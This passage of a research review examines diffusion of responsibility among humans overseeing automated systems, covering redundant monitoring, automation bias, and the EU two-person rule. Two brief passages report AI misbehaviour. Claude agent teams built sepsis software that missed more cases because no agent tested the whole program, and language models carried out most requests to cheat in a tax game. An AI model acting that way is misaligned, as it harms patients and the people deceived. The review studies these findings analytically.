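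These ratings may be fairly accurate, because a partner actually reduces a participant's influence here, unlike in the balloon game. In a pair, her choice has a one in two chance of counting. In a group of five, her vote is decisive only if the other four split evenly, which has a probability of 6/16, or 0.375, if they choose at random. The table compares these chances with her average ratings, rescaled so that choosing alone is 1 and having no choice is 0.

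| Who chose | Rated responsibility, rescaled | Chance of being decisive | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of two players | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority of five | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Another player | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings match the chance of being decisive better than they match an equal division of responsibility. An equal division would make the drop from two people to five much steeper. The comparison is rough because the rescaling assumes that people felt no responsibility when someone else chose, and because voters who tend to agree are decisive less often.

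El Zein and colleagues had expected that being in a team would make it easier for people to claim successes and disown failures. Participants rated themselves more responsible after wins than after losses, but this gap was about the same in teams as alone. When the team had followed their choice, they claimed extra credit for a win but did not disown a loss. They disowned losses more when they had chosen alone. However, a loss only meant missing a bonus, and people might behave differently if a team decision had hurt someone.

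The researchers also recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and is about as precise in time as EEG. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the result appeared, the response was strongest when participants had chosen alone and weakened steadily across the other three conditions (d = 0.50 at its peak). This resembles the weaker response in the balloon game, but El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that the signal might partly reflect learning, since participants thought they were learning which gambles were best. Before the choice, signs that the brain was preparing a hand movement were also weaker in teams, though this result was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

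People may seek out shared decisions as well as respond to them. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) let 125 people, and then another 496, choose a lottery alone or vote on one as part of a group. The worse their last result, the more of them switched from deciding alone to deciding with others. They may have wanted protection from regret, as El Zein and Bahrami propose, but a bad loss also gives people reason to doubt their own judgement and join a group to get other opinions.

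### More than one partner

Few researchers have varied group size while measuring felt responsibility. The balloon experiments used only one partner at a time, and El Zein and colleagues compared two team sizes. Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco's *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (2002) covered a wider range, with 122 students in groups of two, four, six and eight. The experimenters gave each group what they called an intelligence test, then chose at random whether to tell it that it had done very well or badly. Members divided 100 points of responsibility among everyone in the group, including themselves.

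Responsibility fell in proportion to group size, as the researchers had predicted from a model in which each member of a pair accepts 50% and each member of a group of eight accepts 12.5%. But the method nearly guarantees this result. If eight people each divide 100 points among all eight, the average share has to be 12.5, even if everyone feels wholly responsible. Members could depart from the pattern only by giving themselves more or less than they gave others. Some did, though not always in their own favor. Pairs put more responsibility on the partner after failure than after success, whereas members of four-person groups tended to accept the blame for failure.

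A free rating scale is better for this purpose because the ratings don't have to add up to 100. In El Zein and colleagues' data, most of the drop in felt responsibility comes with the first partner, and adding three more people lowers it further by less than a third as much. But two team sizes are too few to draw a curve, and the pairs and groups of five used different decision rules.

### When ratings and judged intervals disagree

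Rated responsibility and temporal binding both usually fall when people follow orders. If they measure a single feeling of control, having a partner who could act should also lower both. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) tested this online in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, using a growing circle instead of a balloon. The partner was "Bobby", a smiling face introduced as an artificial agent. According to *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), participants learned that Bobby would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle.

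When a participant pressed the space bar to stop the circle, a tone sounded. The circle changed colour 600 to 1,000 milliseconds later (750 to 1,250 in the second experiment). Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted, and rated their control from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed data from 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, which added a condition where Bobby could watch but not act. In the table, a lower ratio of reproduced to actual gap means stronger binding.

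| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Reproduced gap ÷ actual gap, first experiment | Reproduced gap ÷ actual gap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 72 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby could only watch | – | 70 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby could act | 63 | 62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people said they had less control (d = 0.28 and 0.58), but binding was stronger (d = 0.24 and 0.28). Neither measure changed significantly when Bobby could only watch.

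There is strong evidence that ratings dropped, but much weaker evidence that binding increased. Even with both experiments combined, the Bayes factor for the increase was 3, which only just reaches the usual threshold. When Bobby watched, binding was between its levels in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either, so it isn't clear that binding grows only when a partner can act. Le and colleagues also report a significant test of whether Bobby affected the two measures differently, but it compared ratios close to 1 with ratings out of 100, so it would probably have been significant even if binding had not changed.

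Le and colleagues argue that ratings reflect a conscious judgement about who was responsible, while binding reflects a more automatic sense of having caused something. A player who steps in when she could have left the job to Bobby might feel strongly that she caused the result and still recognise that it didn't depend only on her. They also suggest that binding grows with the number of options, since a player with a partner can press or leave it to him, while a lone player has to press to avoid the worst loss.

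This second idea would also explain the obedience experiments, because orders take an option away. Under orders, ratings would fall because somebody else made the decision, and binding would fall because the participant had less choice, so the two would fall together without measuring the same thing. With a partner, ratings would fall because somebody else could affect the result, while binding would rise because the participant had more options.

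Differences in attention to the tone might also explain the result. The tone had one pitch if the participant stopped the circle, another if Bobby did and a third if nobody did. Participants therefore had more reason to listen closely to it when Bobby could act, and closer attention might have changed when the gap seemed to begin. Using the same tone whoever acted would remove this problem.

Other studies of binding with partners have found the opposite. In *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* (Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021), 19 people pressed a key alone or at the same moment as an experimenter. The pitch of the tone that followed indicated whether they had cost a stranger nothing, 1 yen or 200 yen. Pressing together weakened binding when the stranger lost 200 yen but had no significant effect otherwise. *Sense of agency in joint action*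 (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a review of tasks that people perform jointly, reports that binding disappeared even for a participant's own contribution when a machine replaced the human partner.

Unlike in the circle game, people in these tasks acted together instead of waiting to see who would act. But if a partner can strengthen or weaken binding depending on the task, researchers can't use binding in place of ratings in a new setting just because the two agreed in an earlier one.

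### Less control and less action

Silver and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency may underlie the bystander effect and social loafing (putting in less effort when work is pooled). That explanation requires that people act less because they feel less control, which none of these experiments shows.

Participants acted less often when they had a partner. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, they stopped the circle on about 82% of trials when alone, and on 68% and 66% when their partner, Bobby, could also act. But Bobby stepped in only when the circle was nearly full, and participants could no longer press after that, so someone who waited exactly as long as she did when alone would have stopped fewer circles. People who acted more often did not give reliably different control ratings.

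The results with the faulty pump suggest that people can act less often without feeling less in control. Participants in the study by Ciardo and colleagues stopped the balloon on 79% of trials when alone and about 55% with the robot. They stopped it on 89% of trials with the new pump and about 60% with the faulty one. The faulty pump reduced stopping at least as much as the robot did, but it had no significant effect on felt control.

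Even where ratings fell, they fell only slightly. In the balloon and circle games, having a partner who could act lowered them by 4% to 10% of the scale's length, far less than orders did in the experiments by Caspar and colleagues. The ratings also come only from trials on which the participant acted, so they don't measure how responsible people feel when they hold back, which a theory of bystanders needs to explain.

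Holding back was often sensible, too. In the scanner version of the balloon game, fewer balloons burst when participants had a partner, and they lost an average of 26 points per trial, compared with 40 when they played alone. To separate the effect of felt control from this kind of calculation, researchers would have to lower felt control without changing the payoffs, perhaps by giving lone players a distracting second task, and then see whether they let more balloons burst. They would also need to check that the players were still watching the balloon.

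## Several people checking the same automated system

Participants in the balloon game could watch the danger grow and decide when to act, but someone overseeing an automated system often gets no such warning. The system is usually right, so the overseer has to keep checking it to notice its rare errors. To avoid relying on one person, organisations often add a second. For example, two pilots monitor an autopilot, and two radiologists read the same mammogram. The benefit depends on how much less carefully each person checks because of the other, and on how often both miss the same fault.

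### Social loafing

Social loafing, the drop in effort when work is pooled, occurs even in simple physical tasks. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, a task closer to an overseer's. Three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

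Loafing is a reduction in effort, so it can occur without diffusion of responsibility. A technician may feel fully responsible for the pump and still check its gauges less often, because her colleague's checks make some of hers unnecessary.

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing and found that people tried less hard in groups than alone, with an average effect of d = 0.44. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen group member would try harder than a randomly chosen lone worker about 38% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

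A much larger meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), combined 622 effect sizes from about 320,000 people and found no such average effect. People worked harder in some teams and less hard in others, depending on whether the team could do without their contribution, whether they could compare themselves with other members, and whether anyone could evaluate them individually. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) add that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they studied it mainly in laboratories. In the field studies they review, people often worked harder in groups than alone.

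An average of zero is a poor guide to duplicate checking, though. If two people watch the same gauges for the same faults, the team can often do without one of them. And if only their joint result counts, nobody can tell which of them was paying attention. We would expect loafing in these conditions.

Torka and colleagues also found that people who had worked harder in a team reported doing so, but people who had put in less effort did not report that. So if a manager asks two overseers whether they still check as carefully as they would alone, a yes is weak evidence that they do.

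### How far two reviewers can slacken

Suppose a lone reviewer catches 80% of a system's faults. Two reviewers who each catch 80%, independently of each other, miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and so catch 96% between them. If each slackens and catches only a proportion x, the pair still does at least as well as one careful person provided that

(1 − x)^2 ≤ 0.2

which means that x must be at least 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. Each reviewer's catch rate could fall from 80% to 55%, a drop of nearly a third, before the pair did worse than one person.

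That margin depends on the reviewers missing different faults. Suppose instead that 10% of faults are invisible to both, perhaps because the display doesn't show them or the training didn't cover them. A lone reviewer who catches 80 of every 100 faults then catches 80 of the 90 visible ones, or 89%. If two reviewers find the visible faults independently, the same calculation gives the figures in this table.

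| Faults that neither reviewer can see | Pair's catch rate if neither slackens | Lowest individual catch rate at which the pair matches one careful person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 55% |
| 10% | 89% | 60% |
| 15% | 85% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, a lone reviewer already catches every visible fault, so a second adds nothing, and the pair does worse than one careful reviewer as soon as both make less effort. Extra reviewers also don't help catch faults that none of them can see. If 10% of faults are invisible, a third reviewer who works as hard as the first two raises the catch rate only from 89% to just under 90%.

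### Monitoring at the same time

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether two people watching the same automated system catch more of its failures than one. Participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback afterwards.

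Partners who did not expect individual feedback made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback did about as well individually as people working alone, so together they found more.

A 25% drop would not normally cancel the benefit of a second person. If a lone monitor catches 80% of failures and each partner catches 60%, a pair whose misses are independent still catches 84%. The pair loses its advantage only if a lone monitor would have caught more than about 89%, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. Shared misses seem likely, since both partners were watching the same system while busy with the same other tasks. Or the pairs may have been slightly better and the experiments too small to show it.

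*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* similarly reports that people who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss surprising failures, and that expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

Skitka compared 48 student pairs with 48 students working alone in a simple flight simulation. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The instruments were always accurate, and participants knew this. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If the second person had been an independent check, we would expect pairs to miss an average of only about 0.6 unannounced events out of six, and an experiment of this size would probably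 have detected an improvement that large.

However, the two people in each of these pairs had unequal roles. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A co-pilot who noticed an event had to tell the pilot, who was busy using a joystick to keep a moving target centred. The experiment is a realistic warning that a second person with other work to do may add very little, but it can't show whether either person loafed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the crew comparison in 2000.

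Researchers often cite the student experiment together with a 2001 study of professional aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as evidence that crews do no better than individuals. The 2001 study appears to be the pilot simulation that Skitka describes as a companion to the student experiment. If so, it tested only two-person crews, with no lone pilots for comparison, so it can show that crews make these errors but not that they make as many as one person would.

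### Checking one after the other

Earlier experiments suggested that seeing the first person's decisions strongly affects how carefully a second person checks. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, people proofreading a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people following a less reliable colleague did not. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey gave participants a quality-control task alongside two other tasks. People checking second reduced their effort substantially when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. When they could not see them, neither partner reduced their effort. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

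Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, meant to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Moving the mouse over an image sharpened a small part of it, so Cymek could record where people looked and for how long. In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see the first inspector's marks. In the second, they saw scripted marks that they thought were the first inspector's. These marks correctly showed every target in the first three-quarters of the images but none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

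| Share of targets found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Marks visible (last quarter of images) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

Neither inspector put in less effort when the marks were hidden. Two people who each found 40% of the targets independently would together find about 64%, so the pairs did slightly better than two lone inspectors would have. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6). The visible marks may have made first inspectors more careful, because they expected a colleague to see their work.

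Cymek found no clear advantage for either method in the pairs' combined results. That conclusion is uncertain because each group had only about 20 people and the pairs were artificial. The computers were not connected, so Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the results of people who had worked separately. The second inspectors who saw marks on the images did not see what their supposed partners had found. A real partner would have marked some targets in the last quarter and missed others, and those marks might have reassured the second inspector that the rest of the image was clear.

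Pairs also raised more false alarms, about three per pair over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for a person working alone in the first experiment. The increase matters in hospitals. Cymek reports that in some studies of real mammograms, two radiologists found slightly more cancers than one. Other studies found no difference, or found that false alarms outweighed the extra detections. In one Dutch study, radiologists found slightly more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms when the second could not see the first one's verdict.

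The evidence Cymek cites on medicines comes from interviews, which suggest that double-checking a dose can reduce each person's sense of responsibility, that staff skip the check under time pressure, and that they tend to defer to the more senior person. Interviews can identify possible problems, but they can't show whether a second check prevents more errors than it encourages. The few studies of double-checking in high-risk industries have not shown that two people detect more errors than one.

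The first inspector can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot arm that appeared to have inspected and marked them. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, and students working alone found 4.2, but both groups searched as much of each board, spent as long searching and felt equally responsible for the task.

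Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving the mouse but looked less attentively. If so, people can do a worse job without feeling less responsible, and a record of where they looked would not show it. The result is borderline, since it was significant in a one-sided test but, judging by the published statistics, would not have been in a two-sided one. The groups had also had different practice by the last quarter, because students working alone had spent most of the session finding defects themselves, while the others had mainly looked at defects the robot had already marked.

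### Noticing a fault without reporting it

Even if several overseers notice a fault, somebody has to report it. In 2019, Insiya Hussain and colleagues described a "voice bystander effect" among employees, based on a company survey and experiments. People were less likely to raise a problem with a manager when their colleagues also knew about it. The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, since each employee can assume that someone else will mention the problem.

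As with mass e-mails, some of this silence may be sensible. If all five technicians know that the warning light is unreliable, each has good reason to assume the supervisor already knows. But if all five reason this way, he never finds out. Adding overseers can therefore make it more likely that someone notices a fault but less likely that any given overseer mentions it. Experiments like Cymek's can't detect this problem, because a fault counts as found as soon as either person marks it.

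### The European two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act requires a second human check in one case, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is important because police and border forces are likely to be among the main users. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

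Because both people must confirm the match, either can block it. If they judge independently and each catches 80% of false matches, only 4% get through. But the pair also rejects more true matches than one person would. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them, the two together reject nearly 10%.

The experiments support the Act's use of the word "separately". Cymek and Manzey found loafing only when the second person could see a reliable colleague's verdicts, and the later experiments give no reason to think that pairs do worse when those verdicts are hidden. The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, so an organisation could satisfy the wording by having both people sign off on the same screen. Seeing that a colleague has confirmed the match might make a reviewer more careful, because she knows she is the last person who can stop a mistake. But it also gives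 her a reason to believe that the match is correct, and the experiments with reliable partners suggest that this often has the stronger effect.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second doesn't make the two reviewers independent. Both look at the same pair of photographs and know that the system flagged it as a match. If the two faces are very alike, both reviewers may make the same mistake, however careful they are. These cases are the shared blind spots in the earlier table, and the system is likely to produce many of them because it selects faces that resemble each other.

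### Leaving the decision to one person

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, ask how a group could avoid diffusion. They consider procedures in which people act in turn and know what everyone before them has done. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion if at least two people can be responsible for the same outcome.

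They prove that any such procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, one person will at some point be able to bring about any of the possible outcomes alone. The earlier steps may determine who that person is. If only two people take part, one of them must have this power from the start.

We can apply this definition to a version of the two-person rule in which the second officer sees the first officer's answer. If both confirm a false match, both are responsible because each could have stopped it, so there is diffusion. If the first officer rejects a true match, her colleague never gets to decide. The first officer could not have guaranteed that the match would go through, because her colleague might have rejected it. Nobody is therefore responsible for the missed match under this definition. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision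 Making* (2025) proves that a procedure avoids such gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

The results don't cover people who decide without seeing each other's choices, and Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and a dictator. Giving one person the final say also doesn't always prevent diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill or override the president's veto, so in their model it can secure either outcome. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both could have made it law, and both are responsible for its failure.

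The main limit for our purposes is that this kind of diffusion doesn't measure how responsible anyone feels. Two officers who can each block a match can both prevent a mistake, and both may feel fully responsible for doing so. Taking away one officer's veto would remove diffusion in the formal sense, but it would also remove the second chance to catch a false match. An organisation that mainly wants fewer mistakes should therefore keep both vetoes, though one that mainly wants to know whom to hold to account might accept the loss.

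### What might keep both people checking

Expecting individual feedback has the best experimental support. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, it restored the advantage of having a second person. The meta-analysis by Torka and colleagues also found that effort depends on whether anyone can evaluate individuals.

Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to improve their performance. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect on how well they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only after the fact, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Professional pilots may also feel watched in a simulator regardless of what they are told, so imposing accountability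 would improve their performance less than that of students who expect only a team score.

Separate logging means recording each reviewer's verdict before they see the other's. None of these experiments tested logging on its own, but it makes individual feedback possible. It would also show how often two reviewers miss the same fault, if the organisation knows which faults are present. Airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage, so they know what screeners should find. An organisation could similarly plant known errors in a system's output and compare how many each reviewer catches alone with how many the two catch together, to see whether the second person adds anything.

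Evidence from people is mixed on whether naming one owner prevents diffusion of responsibility. In the Halloween experiment, making one child responsible raised stealing when no child was identifiable and seemed to lower it when at least one was. Naming one technician the pump's owner might likewise make her more careful and her colleagues less careful, unless somebody also keeps track of what they do.

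Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy with AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They had Anthropic's Claude models build software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, working either as one agent or as a manager with eight programmers. Averaged across models, software built by lone agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than software built by teams. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but appointing a safety lead did in most models, especially together with a written safety specification. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap. These results are an analogy for human overseers, not evidence about them, because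 the agents divided a job between them instead of checking the same thing twice, and their training to follow instructions closely may have kept them within their own part. The researchers also did not measure felt responsibility, the subject of the theory about people.

Training can reduce some errors. In Skitka's experiment, students taught about common mistakes people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not help significantly, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Training did not reduce the number of events students missed when the aid failed to announce them, perhaps because it is easier to question a message than to notice that one is missing.

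None of these measures does much about shared blind spots, because two people who try harder will still miss a fault that their screen doesn't show. Giving the second reviewer different information would probably help more. For the pump, one technician could watch the control panel while the other listens to the bearing.

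## One overseer and a system that advises or restricts

Many overseers have no colleague watching the same screen. A technician alone at night might work with software that recommends whether to stop a pump, or that locks every button except the one it rates as safe. No other person shares her duty, so if she feels less responsible, it must be because of how she treats the software.

In obedience experiments by Caspar and colleagues, participants felt much less responsible when they had to obey an order, even a random one, but still felt largely responsible when they could ignore the order. These results suggest that software that leaves only one working button should greatly reduce felt responsibility, while software that only recommends should have little effect. The first prediction has held up better than the second.

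### Fewer ways to save a drone

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 online participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. Towards the end of each video, a sound warned them of a critical situation, such as a low battery or strong wind. Ten seconds later, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, or to reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the AI left the right action selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were responsible for that crash.

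People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. Judging by the published test statistic, the number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings, a very large effect. People with one option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less.

Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so these ratings don't match anyone's actual influence. In El Zein and colleagues' team gambles, felt responsibility roughly followed the chance of being decisive. Here that chance was zero for everyone, but people who seemed to have a choice still felt responsible.

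The groups also had different histories by the tenth round, which could explain part of the difference in felt responsibility. Participants with one option had saved every drone unless they rejected the action or ran out of time, so the last crash was probably the first they saw, and the AI had offered them only a wrong action. The others had already crashed some drones by choosing badly, which gave them a reason to suspect themselves again. Researchers could test whether this history matters by letting the AI fail in earlier rounds too.

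It isn't clear that people who felt less responsible held the developer or the AI more responsible instead. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Faas and colleagues conclude that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ either, although their test found a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people felt less responsible than that they shifted responsibility to the AI.

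Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) report in *Give Me a Choice* that the same participants also rated their autonomy and how meaningful the task was. After the first round, people with one option rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on a seven-point scale than the other groups did. This gap was 0.7 to 1.0 points after the fifth round and no larger after the ninth, but the gap in meaningfulness kept widening. The session took about 40 minutes, so it can't show how doing this work for a year would affect someone.

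### Safety and responsibility

Participants with one option made the best decisions, but the design guaranteed this because the option was always the right one. They could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. In a real system, an overseer with one option can do no better than the software that chose it, except by rejecting it. If the software is right in 95 of 100 emergencies, she can save at most 95 drones, and the software could save as many without her.

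According to Faas and colleagues, restricting an overseer's choices can make a system safer, but it can also undermine the responsibility that was a reason for having an overseer. They suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, since people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

This compromise brought little measurable benefit. Overall, people with two or four options were not significantly more accurate than people with six. In one statistical model, people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two early in the task, but the gap had almost closed by the ninth round. Narrowing the options may therefore help beginners but not people who have had some practice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when the only design that improves performance leaves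 the human nothing to decide.

They also warn against pseudo-choices, meaning options that can't change the outcome. In their own final round, having several useless options was enough to make people feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. A company could exploit this by adding buttons that do nothing useful. Its overseers would then feel responsible without having the power over the outcome that Sterz and colleagues treat as a condition of moral responsibility, so high ratings of felt responsibility don't prove that overseers can affect the outcome.

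The participants were lay people in a simulation, and they were paid £6.32 whether or not they saved the drones. The central finding rests on a single question, which participants answered once, after a crash. Nobody rated their responsibility for a drone they had saved, so it is unclear whether people with one option would also have taken less credit.

### Advice that people can overrule

Software that only recommends leaves every option open. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, studied this situation and measured felt responsibility directly. Participants sorted items into intact and defective ones with the help of an automated classifier, which they could always overrule. Douer and Meyer also calculated how much each person contributed to the decisions:

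share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice, Y is the classifier's verdict, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her choice that remains once we know the verdict. Suppose she calls half the items defective, so H(X) is 1. If she agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, whatever its verdict, H(X|Y) is 0.47 and her share is 47%. If she always agrees, her share is zero. The formula doesn't account for whether her disagreements are sensible, so someone who ignored the classifier and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

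Participants who could distinguish the items well rated their responsibility at 4.9 on average with a mediocre classifier and 3.9 with an accurate one. Those who distinguished them poorly gave average ratings of 4.3 and 2.5. According to the model, the ideal share of responsibility for this second group was 69% with the mediocre classifier and 12% with the accurate one. These participants relied too little on the accurate classifier because they overestimated their own ability.

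So people can feel much less responsible even when they remain just as free to choose, which we would not expect from the experiment with ignorable orders. The difference may be that the advice is informative. Ignoring an accurate classifier usually means making a mistake, whereas ignoring a fellow student's order to give a shock doesn't reduce accuracy, because the order contains no information about the right answer.

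Participants also rated how responsible another person would be in the same situation, and those ratings fell in a similar pattern, which suggests that the lower ratings of their own responsibility weren't excuses. In a further analysis, the classifier's perceived quality explained more of the effect on felt responsibility than participants' actual contribution did. That analysis is correlational, but it suggests that a system's reputation, as well as its performance, could affect how responsible people feel.

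People often follow advice they are free to refuse, even when they have better information available. Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulation, half of them with an automated aid that announced events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate.

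Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events compared with 84. People can fail to check a machine even when they don't think it is infallible. On average, these participants guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

### Moral choices made with a machine

Sorting items is a matter of skill, and people might guard their responsibility more carefully when making moral choices. Most experiments on moral advice, though, record what people choose and don't measure how responsible they feel. In a dissertation, Wolff found that advice from an AI changed people's answers to moral dilemmas about as much as advice from a human did. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to respect moral rules reliably influenced answers, while advice to maximise the overall benefit had little effect. These results don't show whether the advice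 changed how responsible people felt, because they could have felt wholly responsible for their answers and simply found the advice persuasive.

A 2025 study by Salatino and colleagues, which covers agency and responsibility as well as choices, comes closer to oversight. Faas and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's behaviour heavily influences human decisions in morally difficult situations. *The moral decision making during human AI interaction* describes a related experiment in which military participants acted as drone operators, and notes that earlier work has linked greater AI autonomy to reduced responsibility, especially in moral contexts. However, *Robots in the moral loop* points out that most research on moral advice from machines uses short encounters and dilemmas with only two answers. Officers and doctors can usually delay, ask for more information or choose something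 in between.

People can also delegate dishonest acts to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had participants watch ten die rolls in private and report the numbers, for one cent per point. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and somebody who always reported a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. How they instructed the machine made a large difference to how honest the reports were.

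| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating does less damage to people's self-respect when they don't have to state it explicitly. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls this "a convenient moral distance" in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from participants' behavior. When they asked about moral emotions afterwards, they found no clear pattern.

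The dial may also exaggerate the effect. It had seven settings, and if only the one for maximum accuracy counted as honest, people who chose at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Changing the labels at the dial's ends made little difference, but some people may still have seen a middle setting as a harmless compromise, without thinking of it as an instruction to lie.

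Whether participants delegated to a machine or a person mattered much less. When they wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between human and machine recipients. In a tax game, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the participants' income and humans 85.0%. But human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% to 95%. A human agent's conscience may lead them to refuse, and people who delegated to those models often lost that check, however they felt about their own part.

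### Holding an operator to account

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. If people do this because they feel less answerable for the result, making them answerable should help. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people, and their results concern participants who perceived themselves as accountable. That perception matters because, among the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues, feeling accountable, and not merely being held accountable, was associated with fewer errors.

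Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a more encouraging result in 2000 when they made operators accountable for accuracy. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins cites that experiment and a 2017 one by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little of the research on accountability deals with people who work with machines. The evidence is therefore thin, and the best-known experiment, now 26 years old, predates systems that can produce fluent arguments for their recommendations. Such arguments may be harder to question than a warning message. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does list accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with.

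What the operator has to answer for probably matters too. A technician who must explain every unnecessary shutdown, but not every fault she misses, has good reason to accept a recommendation to leave the pump running, so accountability would make her follow the system's advice more often.

None of this shows that accountability works by making people feel more responsible. Someone who expects an inspection may check her instruments just to stay out of trouble.

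### How far advice resembles an order

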